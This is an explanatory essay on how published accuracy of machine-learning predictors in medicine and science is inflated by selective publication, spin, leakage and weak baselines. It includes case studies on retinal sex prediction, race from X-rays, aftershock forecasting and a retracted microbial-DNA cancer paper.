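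Overfitting raises all the results at a given sample size without changing their spread, while selection removes the low results, which raises the average and narrows the spread. To separate the two effects, Saidi and colleagues look for values that reproduce both the average and the variance of the published accuracies at each sample size. They estimate the unknown publication threshold from the lowest accuracies reported at similar sample sizes. In simulations where they knew the true learning curve, the method came close to recovering it.

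If $\beta$ is close to $-0.5$, the overfitting and learning terms have the same shape, and no amount of data can separate them. This problem affects the ceiling less, because both terms vanish in large samples.

The table gives the ceilings that Saidi and colleagues estimated for seven tasks. For three of these tasks, they also found a large study outside the collection they used.

| Task: telling patients from healthy people | Estimated ceiling (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large separate study |
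|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, brain scans | 88% (84–96%) | 91% (85,721 samples) |
| Alzheimer's disease, speech | 79% (75–83%) | |
| Other cognitive impairment, speech | 76% (71–86%) | |
| Schizophrenia, brain scans | 73% (70–81%) | 80% (1,100 samples) |
| Autism, brain scans | 87% (80–93%) | 75% (1,026 samples) |
| Autism, various kinds of data | 72% (65–77%) | |
| ADHD, brain scans | 59% (50–68%) | |

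The most striking estimate is for ADHD, where 18 of the 20 studies reported an accuracy above the estimated ceiling. The interval extends down to 50%, which is no better than guessing when the two groups are the same size. If the estimate is right, these models have very little ability to recognize ADHD for anyone to explain.

The large studies of Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia fall within the estimated intervals, but the autism study falls below its interval. Saidi and colleagues suggest that the autism model could still improve. The method may also have left the ceiling somewhat inflated, especially as the autism estimate comes from only 17 studies. Saidi and colleagues discarded roughly the lowest tenth of results in each collection as outliers, which matters because the method infers the publication threshold from the lowest results.

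A deeper problem is that the method assumes all inflation fades as samples grow, but inflation from some kinds of leakage doesn't. A model that predicts high blood pressure from a list of each patient's medicines has the same unfair advantage with a million patients as with fifty, and the method would count that advantage as real ability. The method can also err in the other direction. Large studies often pool patients from several hospitals, which can make prediction harder and may explain part of the decline. The individual ceilings are therefore rough, but the decline itself is hard to explain if small studies report accurate scores and are published regardless of how high those scores are.

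### Overstatement inside published papers

Selection and exaggeration also happen within papers. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, examined 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 on clinical prediction models that used machine learning. They looked for spin, which is wording that makes results look better than the evidence justifies. In 21 abstracts, researchers recommended their own models for daily practice, and 20 of those studies included no external validation. In the main text of 74 out of 133 papers, researchers recommended clinical use without having externally validated the model. Of the 71 abstracts that stated how well a model separates patients with and without a condition, 53 gave no margin of error.

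The 152 papers came from random batches of search results, so they are a better sample than a list of famous cases. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, counted 1,429 models in the same papers, or about nine per paper. They assessed one model per paper, choosing the one the team recommended or, if there was no recommendation, the most accurate. They also assessed 19 external validations. They rated 148 of the 171 analyses (87%) as having a high risk of bias, often because the study was too small or dealt badly with missing data or overfitting. A high risk of bias means that the reported performance could be wrong. The review excluded work that uses machine learning to enhance the reading of images, so it would probably have excluded the retinal networks.

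*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* describes a review of machine-learning models in oncology that found the same habits: overly strong or leading language in more than half of the studies, and reporting inconsistent with the results in about a quarter.

Chauhan tries to express overstatement as one number per field. The concern behind it is that AI systems which generate hypotheses from published papers will inherit the papers' optimism. The "null result gap" is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate:

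$$\Delta = P(\text{presented as successful} \mid \text{published}) - P(\text{true} \mid \text{published})$$

For psychology, Chauhan estimates a gap of 0.56 by assuming that the literature presents about 92% of hypotheses as successful and subtracting 36%, the share of 100 studies that replicated in a large project. For drug discovery, a rough estimate of 0.60 rests mainly on a report that scientists could reproduce 11 of 53 landmark preclinical cancer studies. For cancer biology, the estimate is 0.35, based on a separate replication project.

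Chauhan calls these order-of-magnitude estimates and says the three fields are not representative because they have unusually good records of replication. The figures for drug discovery and cancer biology both draw on preclinical cancer research but differ by 0.25, which gives an idea of how much the choice of source matters.

The name "null result gap" is also misleading, because both terms in the formula concern published hypotheses and no unpublished null result enters the calculation. If researchers in a field tested 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were true, and published only those 100, the gap would be zero even though 900 null results were missing. The gap measures how far published claims exceed their replication record, but researchers can't use it to estimate how many null results went unpublished.

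### From missing models to missing explanations

For opaque predictors, selective publication most clearly affects how common artifacts appear to be. Kapoor and Narayanan found papers affected by leakage in 17 fields, and leaky models will be overrepresented in print if high scores help a model get published. As an invented example, suppose that researchers train 1,000 predictors, of which 100 have leakage, and that 80% of the leaky ones but only 20% of the others score well enough to publish. The literature then contains 80 leaky predictors and 180 without leakage. A perfect investigation of every published predictor would find leakage in 31% of them, although only 10% of all the predictors had it. The base rate among published predictors can therefore differ a lot from the rate among all trained predictors, even before anyone decides which ones to follow up.

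These studies are much weaker evidence of how often people manage to explain a predictor that works. White and colleagues looked for plans to develop or test models, and a project to explain an existing model would not have met their criteria. McGreivy and Hakim counted claims about speed and computing cost, and Saidi and colleagues analyzed accuracies. None of the three groups counted failed explanations, so we can only infer conclusions about those from how researchers treat other disappointing results.

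The inference is fairly convincing for attempts that nobody writes up, since a team that spends weeks looking for the feature behind a retinal network and finds nothing is in much the same position as McGreivy with his plasma equations. It is weaker for attempts that do get written up, because a network that nobody can explain still works, whereas a slow equation solver has failed at its only purpose.

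## Case histories: sex from retinal photographs and race from X-rays

Researchers have published follow-up studies for years on both the networks that recognize a person's sex from retinal photographs and those that recognize a patient's race from X-rays. Someone counting outcomes would have classified each case differently depending on the year, and could still classify each in more than one way.

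### Early attempts to explain the retinal network

When Poplin and colleagues published their network in 2018, saliency maps were the only clue to how it recognized sex. The maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of the sampled photographs and the blood vessels in 71%, according to Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). Dieck and colleagues list several guesses by eye doctors about what the network had found there, including the distance from the disc to the fovea (the center of sharp vision), the geometry of the vessels, a genetic mosaic in women's cells and, not very seriously, traces of mascara.

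The letter by Dieck and colleagues was a reply to a 2020 paper of the same title, in which Takehiro Yamashita's group in Japan predicted sex without a neural network. They photographed the eyes of 112 young adults, measured about 40 features that eye doctors already had names for, and combined them with a form of logistic regression. The regression selected seven, including the shape of the disc, the path and angle of the main arteries, and the color of the retina around the disc. Together these scored 77.9%, reported in the paper as accuracy but in a later paper from the same group, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, as an AUROC. The difference matters because 76 of the 112 volunteers were men, so always guessing "man" would have been 68% accurate.

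Delavari and colleagues object that testing so many features on one dataset, without correcting for the number of tests, can produce false positives. Later work by Yamashita's group partly answers this. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that 42 features reached an AUROC of 0.804 in 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or older from Kumejima in Japan. Across the group's studies, women had more oval discs, a greener area around the disc and main vessels closer to the fovea. The features did much worse in children with an average age of 8.5, at 63.2%. Delavari and colleagues also object that a network may not use the features Yamashita's group chose to measure, and this remains unanswered because two methods can reach the same answer from different evidence.

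Dieck and colleagues started from a network instead. They first tested whether it relied on the genetic mosaic that arises because each of a woman's cells randomly switches off one of its two X chromosomes. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and so no mosaic, yet the network classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it apparently doesn't need the mosaic. Dieck and colleagues also marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs and found that their sizes and positions barely separated men from women. Color didn't seem essential either, since the network worked well even though they had standardized the photographs in a way that reduced color differences. The remaining candidates were the angles between vessels, which they taught as a cue in their quiz, and features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us".

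### Fourteen hypotheses from one network

Delavari and colleagues used a network to generate hypotheses, then tested them on photographs not used in training. They trained the network to predict sex from about 3,300 photographs, all of healthy eyes so that its predictions couldn't depend on diseases that are more common in one sex. It reached an AUROC of 0.66 on test photographs from one source and 0.73 on those from another. A second network, trained on randomly shuffled labels, did no better than chance.

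Delavari and colleagues then looked at saliency maps, which highlighted the disc, the vessels and, to some extent, the fovea. They also looked at photographs that had been altered step by step to make the network more confident that they came from a man or a woman. Photographs altered toward "man" gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels and their discs became sharper, while those altered toward "woman" gained no tubes and their discs faded. From these images, the researchers guessed that men have more prominent vessels and discs, and they turned the two guesses into 14 measurable hypotheses.

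They tested all 14 on 100 photographs and reported nine significant differences, which they retested on 400 other photographs. Five were still significant after correction for the number of tests. The table gives the differences between men and women, measured in standard deviations. A minus sign means the difference went the opposite way from the hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs | Confirmed |
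|---|---|---|---|
| Men have more vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Men have more branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Men have greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Men have larger optic discs | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessels cover more of men's upper quadrant near the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of men's whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
| Women have a larger vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | −0.02 | No |
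| Vessels cover more of men's lower quadrant near the temple | 0.51 | −0.05 | No |
| Men have a darker ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every difference shrank, and the average fell from about 0.7 to 0.14. This usually happens when researchers pick features because the differences look large in a small sample. If the work had stopped after the first 100 photographs, the literature would now contain nine strong sex differences in the retina, four of which are probably absent or tiny.

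Some of the five confirmed differences are better supported than others. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are reasonable here because each hypothesis named a direction in advance, but two-sided tests would have left only three of the five significant. The 500 photographs also came from 367 patients, so some people contributed more than one. Treating the photographs as independent makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

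Finally, Delavari and colleagues taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each test question, participants saw a man's retina beside a woman's and had to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, indistinguishable from guessing. After about 15 minutes of explanation and practice, they were right 65.9% of the time, and the novices did equally well.

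This is good evidence that people can learn to see something in the photographs, but weaker evidence that they saw the five features. The training included 50 practice questions with the correct answers, and people could have picked up other cues from those. No comparison group practiced without the explanation.

### How much of the accuracy the features explain

AUROC measures how often a predictor picks the man from a random pair of one man and one woman, so the ophthalmologists' 66% is an AUROC of 0.66. Delavari and colleagues note that this roughly matches the network the ophthalmologists were learning from, but it is far below the original network's 0.97. The original was trained on about 540 times as many images, and a network trained on few examples probably learns only the easier cues.

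None of these follow-up studies states what share of the 0.97 its features explain. Any rough estimate compares results from different populations and depends heavily on how one measures the share. The 42 features measured on Kumejima scored 0.30 above chance and the original network scored 0.47 above chance, so by that measure the features account for about 65% of the network's performance.

AUROC is a poor scale for adding up cues, however, because gains become harder near the top. Suppose that a model's scores for men and for women each follow a bell curve of the same width, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

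$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If several cues are independent, their best combination satisfies

$$d^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots$$

The original network's AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a $d^2$ of about 7.1, and the 42 features' AUROC of 0.804 corresponds to 1.5. On this scale, the features account for 21% of the network's performance. If the remaining cues were independent of the measured ones, they could reach an AUROC of 0.95 by themselves.

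The five features that Delavari and colleagues confirmed account for even less. If the features were independent, their $d^2$ values would add up to 0.30, for an AUROC of 0.65. That total is about 41% of the $d^2$ of the group's own network on its better test set, and 4% of the original network's. The true figures are probably lower, because branches, branching points and total length overlap a lot. Even these estimates assume that the networks use the features at all. A better test would run a strong network on photographs in which people had measured the features, and check how much the network's score adds to the measurements.

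The researchers don't claim to have fully explained the network's accuracy. Ipek Oruc, who supervised the experiment with ophthalmologists, told the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health that the gap between 66% and 100% means there are more differences to discover. In 2026, Yamashita and colleagues still called the features behind the network's accuracy elusive.

### Vessel differences in larger groups

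Large studies have confirmed the signal more clearly than the explanation for it. Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026), in *The German National Cohort*, describe retinal photographs of 48,460 people from a population study with 18 centers. Standard networks identified sex from the photographs with 84% accuracy, so the original result was very unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset.

Four of the five confirmed features concern vessels, and all four are greater in men. Studies with thousands of participants have since found sex differences in retinal vessels, but they have not consistently found these four.

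Injety, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Ethnicity-Stratified Normative Retinal Vascular Features from the UK Biobank Using Deep Learning*, measured retinal vessels in 6,843 healthy participants. Men's vessels were narrower on average and less winding than women's, with slightly more complex branching. The narrower vessels fit poorly with the thick tubes that appeared in the altered photographs, but the more complex branching fits the confirmed features. Sex differences in the optic disc were small and mostly not significant.

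Some of the confusion may come from combining arteries and veins. Xiang, Muraoka and colleagues (2025), in *OCT-Based Retinal Vasculature Analysis*, measured the largest retinal vessels of 6,981 people in Japan using optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. Men had narrower arteries but wider veins. Injety and colleagues found the same pattern, except that their vein result held only in the wider of two zones around the disc. None of the 14 hypotheses separated arteries from veins, so they did not include this pattern, the vessel difference on which the two large studies agree best. Each difference in the Japanese study is also small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, enough for an AUROC of roughly 0.56.

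Smaller studies disagree about vessel density. *Macular Vascular Geometry Changes With Sex and Age in Healthy Subjects* reports that, in a sample of 305 people, men had more vessel area in the macula (the central retina) than women. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports no sex difference in the density of macular vessels and cites earlier findings in both directions. These studies differ in the part of the retina they cover, the participants' ages and the software that traces the vessels, so they neither confirm nor refute the Vancouver count of vessel branches.

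Part of the missing signal may come from the retina's depth. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length* also reports that women have thinner maculas, in line with earlier work. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a study by Munk and colleagues in which networks recognized sex with an AUROC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional OCT scans. Photographs show thickness only indirectly, but even this indirect signal might explain why some saliency maps highlight the macula.

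An explanation for healthy eyes may not apply to diseased ones. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 2,967 photographs of diabetic eyes, matching men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar. The better network had an AUROC of 0.75. Its maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas the maps for healthy eyes had highlighted the same structures in both sexes. It remains unclear which features the network uses in those regions.

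### Race from X-rays

Race poses a different problem, because it is a social category and need not correspond to any particular anatomy. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognize patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from datasets other than the one used in training, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the datasets and the racial group. Networks also recognized race in mammograms, chest CT scans and X-rays of the hand and neck. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot recognize race from such images.

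Unlike the team behind the retinal network, Gichoya and colleagues published a long search for the cause in the same paper as the finding. They tested how well simple models could recognize race from suspected causes alone, and how well networks could recognize it with a suspected cause removed.

| Information available | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
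| Breast density and age | 0.61 (0.81 from the mammograms) |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with no recorded disease | 0.91–0.95 |
| Chest X-rays without their brightest areas, such as dense bone | 0.95–0.96 |

Damaging the images reduced the networks' accuracy surprisingly little. After one filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, radiologists could not tell that the images were X-rays, but networks still recognized race well. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with all of it. Networks trained on images from a single hospital location or a single type of equipment also did well.

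Jabbour and colleagues found a weaker signal. In their study of 1,296 chest X-rays, which Gichoya and colleagues mention, the AUROC for race was only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the way the study reused earlier training data may have weakened the result, but they had no access to the X-rays to check.

Gichoya and colleagues' experiments show that no suspected cause is sufficient alone. Some may still contribute, and the researchers accept that a combination could be partly responsible. If an AUROC of 0.97 came from ten independent cues of equal strength, each cue alone would score 0.72 by the formulas above. Removing any one would lower the total only to 0.96, so a researcher who removed them one at a time could wrongly reject all ten.

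### Anatomy, equipment and clinical practice

Later researchers have looked for causes in patients' bodies, in the machines that make the images, and in doctors' choices about whom to image and how.

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) reduced each X-ray to the number of pixels of each shade of gray. From these counts, their best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77. Gichoya and colleagues had found no usable signal in average pixel brightness, so the signal must come from how the shades are distributed.

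The 0.77 may overstate how much the shades reveal about patients. It comes from pooling data from four sources, and the same kind of model scored between 0.60 and 0.73 within each source. Black patients supplied about 18% of the images in MIMIC, the largest source, compared with 42% in a large set from Emory University. Recognizing an image's source would therefore help a model predict the patient's race. Burns and colleagues note that performance generally rose with the amount of data, which could also explain part of the increase.

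Pixel counts also can't show whether a difference in shade comes from the patient or the machine, because the shades in an X-ray depend on the patient's build as well as the scanner and its settings. Burns and colleagues therefore repeated the test on images from one scanner model, with the voltage and exposure restricted. A network given the full images still reached 0.99, so high accuracy doesn't require differences between scanner models or in those two settings. The model given only pixel counts was erratic, scoring 0.75 with the voltage restricted and 0.40, which is worse than guessing, with both settings restricted.

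In 2024 Lotter reported that the way X-rays are taken influences how well networks recognize race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes view position as one of the major contributors he identified. The view depends on clinical practice as well as equipment. For example, staff often X-ray a standing patient from behind but a bedridden patient from the front. If members of one racial group are more often too ill to stand, or if hospitals treat them differently, the view carries information about race unrelated to anatomy. External validation can miss this kind of cue, because all the hospitals in a test may follow similar practices. Gichoya and colleagues tested their networks only on patients in the United States.

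Views can't be the whole story, since Burns and colleagues used only frontal X-rays and still got 0.99. (Frontal X-rays include those taken from the front and those taken from behind, so some of the signal could remain.)

Sutariya and Petersen asked a narrower question, whether networks trained to diagnose disease also pick up information about race. They kept such a network fixed and trained only a final layer to predict race from its internal representation. On X-rays from another hospital, this gave an AUROC of 0.62. Training the network on images cropped to the area around the lungs lowered the AUROC to 0.59, and blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.57. On X-rays from the original hospital, neither change made much difference. Some of the signal that carries over between hospitals therefore seems to lie outside the lungs, where it could come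 from soft tissue or from marks and borders on the image.

Heart scans show a similar mixture. *AI can guess racial categories from heart scans* (Lee, 2025) describes a network that distinguished Black from white participants with up to 96% accuracy. Heat maps showed that it relied mostly on areas outside the heart, including fat under the skin and image artifacts such as blur and noise. Blur, unlike fat, is usually not part of the patient's anatomy, so the network's accuracy may come partly from anatomy and partly from artifacts. Black participants in the study had a higher average body-mass index, but the researchers did not directly test whether they had more fat under the skin.

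In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to describe such differences in words. Their system takes small samples from two groups of X-rays, proposes differences between them, and scores each proposal by how well it separates the full groups. They conclude that networks distinguish racial groups by confounders in how hospitals acquire the images, not by anatomy.

That conclusion is stronger than the method can support. The system compares groups of images, and a difference between two groups isn't necessarily one that a network uses. It also uses the vocabulary of radiology reports to describe the differences it proposes, so it may miss anything radiologists have no words for. On test pairs with a known difference, its top-ranked description received 47% of the available credit for accuracy, and 23% on the hard pairs.

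The way hospitals take X-rays explains part of the networks' ability to predict race, and soft tissue probably explains another part, but a large part remains unexplained. None of these studies has combined measured causes into a model that comes close to the networks' accuracy. The result from a single scanner model is the hardest to reconcile with a purely technical explanation, although patients imaged on the same scanner model can still differ in how ill they are, how they are positioned and which department sent them.

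### Predicting death from normal electrocardiograms

Raghunath and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network could predict death from electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that cardiologists had read as normal. Death is a less well-defined target than sex because it happens after the recording and has many causes. The network might detect early heart disease, estimate the patient's age, or pick up traces of the circumstances that led a doctor to order the test. A "normal" reading means only that the cardiologist saw none of the usual abnormalities, so the prediction doesn't have to depend on anything exotic.

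The announcement alone isn't enough to classify this predictor. That would require searching the later literature for attempts to explain it, including papers about other electrocardiogram networks. If the search found nothing, the predictor would be classified as "not followed up", though someone might have tried to explain it and never published.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The table classifies the retinal and race predictors at several dates under two invented rules. The lenient rule accepts any cause that researchers have identified and found again in other data. The strict rule requires the known causes to account for at least 90% of the AUROC above chance.

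| Date | Retina, lenient | Retina, strict | Race, lenient | Race, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | Not followed up | Not followed up | Not yet announced | Not yet announced |
| End of 2020 | Explained | Unexplained after effort | Not yet announced | Not yet announced |
| End of 2022 | Explained | Unexplained after effort | Unexplained after effort | Unexplained after effort |
| End of 2024 | Explained | Unexplained after effort | Artifact | Unexplained after effort |
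| 2026 | Explained | Unexplained after effort | Artifact | Unexplained after effort |

In 2026, one predictor counts as explained and the other as an artifact under the lenient rule, while both count as unexplained under the strict rule. Some entries are also debatable. The race predictor counts as followed up in 2022 only if the search in the original paper qualifies as follow-up, which normally means later work. Anyone who gives more weight to body fat than to camera position could also call it explained rather than an artifact. Recording the share of accuracy each cause accounts for, with the date, would avoid forcing a mixed case into one category.

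The number of distinct predictors is also unclear. The original retinal network predicted smoking too, with an AUROC of 0.71, but this may not be a separate discovery. In the Kumejima data, 69% of men and 15% of women smoked, so sex alone predicts smoking there with an AUROC of 0.78. The features Yamashita and colleagues measured looked more masculine in smokers overall, but did not differ significantly between smokers and nonsmokers of the same sex. Where smoking rates differ this much between the sexes, a network that seems to detect smoking could be detecting sex instead.

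Both predictors have also received far more attention than most. The original paper on race had 23 authors and used nine datasets. Teams in Japan, Germany, Britain and Canada have worked on the retinal signal, which is easier to study because most medical datasets already record the patient's sex. A predictor of some laboratory value might get one attempt to explain it, by a single team that could easily miss an artifact as mundane as the position of the camera. But a predictor that relies on a single obvious feature may need only one attempt, and it would probably never become famous for being mysterious.

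## What failed replications and external validation change

Someone who doubts a published predictor can rerun its code on the original data, reanalyze that data with a simpler model, or test the finished model on data collected elsewhere. Each check misses some kinds of error, so how a predictor is judged depends partly on which checks people happened to run.

Rerunning the code can expose reporting mistakes and results that depended on a lucky random start, but not leakage, because the same leak inflates the accuracy again. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct.

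Comparing a complicated model with a simpler one shows how much of its accuracy depends on the added complexity. In *Bias in Machine Learning Associated With Weak Baselines*, Ellis and Patel predicted 607 diseases in UK Biobank from people's blood proteins, age, sex and education. For most of the diseases, a model using only age, sex and education came within 10% of the full model's average AUROC. A protein model with a high score may therefore be doing little more than estimating people's age. If a simpler model matches a network's score, that doesn't prove the network uses the same information, but it leaves much less reason to think the network has found something new.

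Testing a predictor on outside data shows whether its accuracy holds when the place, patients or equipment change, though it can miss an artifact that both datasets share.

### Why accuracy falls on outside data

When a model is less accurate on new data, it may have relied on an artifact of the original data, or the new patients or machines may be different. Korot and colleagues looked for the reason when their retinal network's accuracy at recognizing sex fell from 86.5% in UK Biobank to 78.6% at an eye hospital. The hospital used a different camera model, its patients were about eight years older on average, and 43% of the photographs showed disease at the fovea. The network was right on 85.4% of the 144 photographs without foveal disease, almost matching its accuracy in UK Biobank, but on 69.4% of the 108 with it.

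The new camera is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop, since the hospital used it for the healthy foveas too. (With only 144 photographs, the 85.4% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a small camera effect is still possible.) The outside accuracy mostly reflects the mix of patients. If $w$ is the share of photographs with foveal disease, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 69.4\% \times w + 85.4\% \times (1-w)$$

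At a clinic where $w$ was 10%, the same network would be right about 84% of the time if nothing else changed. A model can look better or worse in a single outside test depending on which patients the hospital treats.

A newer model that estimates age from retinal photographs is harder to judge. Takahiro Ninomiya's team at Tohoku University in Japan trained it on 50,595 photographs of 27,214 adults without disease. HealthDay (2026) reports an average error of 2.78 years in internal validation, 3.39 years in an outside group of 135 eyes and 8.63 years in another of 4,992. Tohoku University (2026) names AlzEye, a database from Moorfields Eye Hospital in Britain, as an outside dataset. AlzEye is presumably the source of the larger group. If so, the patients' ancestry, their eye health and the cameras may all have differed from the training data.

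A model with an average error of 8.63 years might overestimate everyone's age by that amount, in which case it would still rank people by age perfectly, and subtracting a constant would correct it. But if the errors scattered in both directions, the model might be almost useless. For ages that follow a bell curve, guessing the average age for everyone gives an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations, or 8.8 years if the standard deviation is 11.

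The distinction matters because Ninomiya's team interprets the gap between predicted and actual age as a sign of health. The gap was larger in people with diabetes, heart disease or stroke. But if sick and healthy people were photographed at different places, a constant error at one place could look like accelerated aging.

Researchers can separate these causes with more data. Photographing the same people with both cameras isolates the effect of the equipment, and comparing patients of the same age and health at both sites isolates much of the effect of the population. Retraining the model at the new site shows whether a usable signal exists there, although the retrained model could learn a local artifact.

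Sometimes the original score was too high. *Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification* examines three published models with reported AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.95. The researchers' own models scored 0.71 to 0.79 on the same validation data. On three outside datasets, all six models scored between 0.44 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Unless someone identifies the cause, a predictor whose score falls this far belongs under "does not hold up".

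### How often accuracy falls

Most models do worse on outside data, but usually not by enough to change their outcome. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and outside results for 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. Performance fell on outside data for 70 of them (81%), compared with the half or so expected by chance alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

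*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed models that use routine hospital records to warn that a patient in intensive care will get worse. In external validation, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%, and the changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

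A loss of 0.037 would take a model from 0.850 to 0.813, which leaves about nine-tenths of its advantage over guessing. So the finding that half fell by more than 0.05 does not mean that half failed. But a loss of 0.391 would reduce even a perfect model to 0.609.

Part of the average drop may come from how Rockenschaub and colleagues selected results, rather than from the new hospitals. When a study compared several algorithms, they recorded the one that did best internally, and its score was probably partly luck.

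The larger problem is that only 84 of the 572 studies (14.7%) included an external validation, although the share rose from 7.1% in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022. Two well-known public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 70 of the 84 studies and were the only data in 36, so external validation often meant developing a model on one and testing it on the other.

Of the 572 studies, 82 reported an AUROC on both internal and external data, and about 41 of those showed a drop of more than 0.05 on the external data. The share for all 572 could therefore be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 490 would have dropped that much, to 93%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are implausible, but we can use the 82 studies to narrow the range only if the tested models resemble the untested ones.

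Reviews from other fields find the same shortage of outside tests. In *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease*, a 2026 review, 95 of 270 studies (35.2%) had some form of external validation. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, also from 2026, covers 110 models, but researchers had tested only one on independent outside data. It scored 0.590 and 0.523 in two groups of patients, though one poor result is too little evidence to dismiss the other 109 models. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a model that uses brain scans had 96.4% accuracy in internal tests and 98.2% on outside data, while one that uses voice recordings fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78.

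### A deep network for aftershocks

In 2018, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues at Harvard and Google reported in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* that a neural network could forecast where the aftershocks of a large earthquake would occur. They divided the area around each earthquake into cells and calculated how the earthquake had changed the stress in each one. The network used these changes to predict which cells would have aftershocks. It scored an AUROC of 0.849 on test data, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb failure stress change, a standard measure of whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping.

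DeVries and colleagues also tried to explain what the network had learned. They found three simple measures of the size of the stress change that each accounted for more than 98% of the variance in the network's predictions. A reader in 2018 could reasonably have counted the case as explained.

A year later, Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, matched the network's performance with a logistic regression that had two adjustable parameters. It needed only the distance of each cell from the fault rupture and the average distance the fault had slipped. The original network had 12 inputs and six layers of 50 nodes, which *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019) counts as 13,451 parameters:

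$$(12 \times 50 + 50) + 5 \times (50 \times 50 + 50) + (50 + 1) = 13{,}451$$

Distance does so well because aftershocks cluster near the rupture, so a model that ranks nearby cells above distant ones will get most pairs right. Coulomb stress change can be negative close to the fault, where it ranks some cells below distant ones even though aftershocks occur there too. The network's large lead was therefore over a weak baseline, much like those McGreivy and Hakim found in fluid dynamics.

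By the definitions used here, this case is probably best classified as "explained", because the accuracy remained and two named features of the earthquake account for nearly all of it. Forecasting aftershocks this well turned out not to require a deep network. A strict coder might still wait for a test on new earthquakes, because Mignan and Broccardo reanalyzed the original data.

Other coders could defend different answers. Someone who classifies the headline claim, that deep learning forecasts aftershocks better than simpler methods, would choose "does not hold up". Mignan (2019) leans this way in *Forecasting aftershocks*, writing that artificial intelligence "made a simple problem overly complex".

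A third coder might choose "artifact" because the data scientist Rajiv Shah argued that leakage and poor model selection invalidated the experiment. Shah wrote in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (Towards Data Science) that *Nature* declined to correct the paper because DeVries and colleagues mainly wanted insight into the natural world and were less concerned with the details of the algorithm. According to Synced (2019), the original team's reply to Shah was sometimes acerbic and questioned his knowledge of earthquakes. Leakage could have inflated the scores of both the simple model and the network, so their matching scores don't settle the dispute.

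### Cancer from microbial DNA

The second reanalysis, of a 2020 paper in *Nature*, had a clearer result. Gregory Poore and colleagues had reported that they could identify a patient's type of cancer from traces of microbial DNA. They used existing genetic sequences from more than 10,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. Most DNA in a tumor sample is human, so they set aside the human fragments, matched the rest to known microbes and trained models on the counts. The models distinguished many types of cancer with high accuracy.

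In 2023 Abraham Gihawi and colleagues reported two serious errors in this analysis. The first was that some of the supposed microbial genomes in the reference database contained human sequences, so the software wrongly matched millions of human fragments to bacteria.

The second error was in a later step called normalization, which was supposed to remove differences between laboratories. It gave each type of cancer its own distinctive values, even for microbes that the software had not found. Suppose, for example, that a microbe has a count of zero in every sample. If normalization turns those zeros into 3.1 for breast cancer and 3.4 for bladder cancer, a model can use these values to tell the two cancers apart perfectly, even though the software never detected the microbe. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

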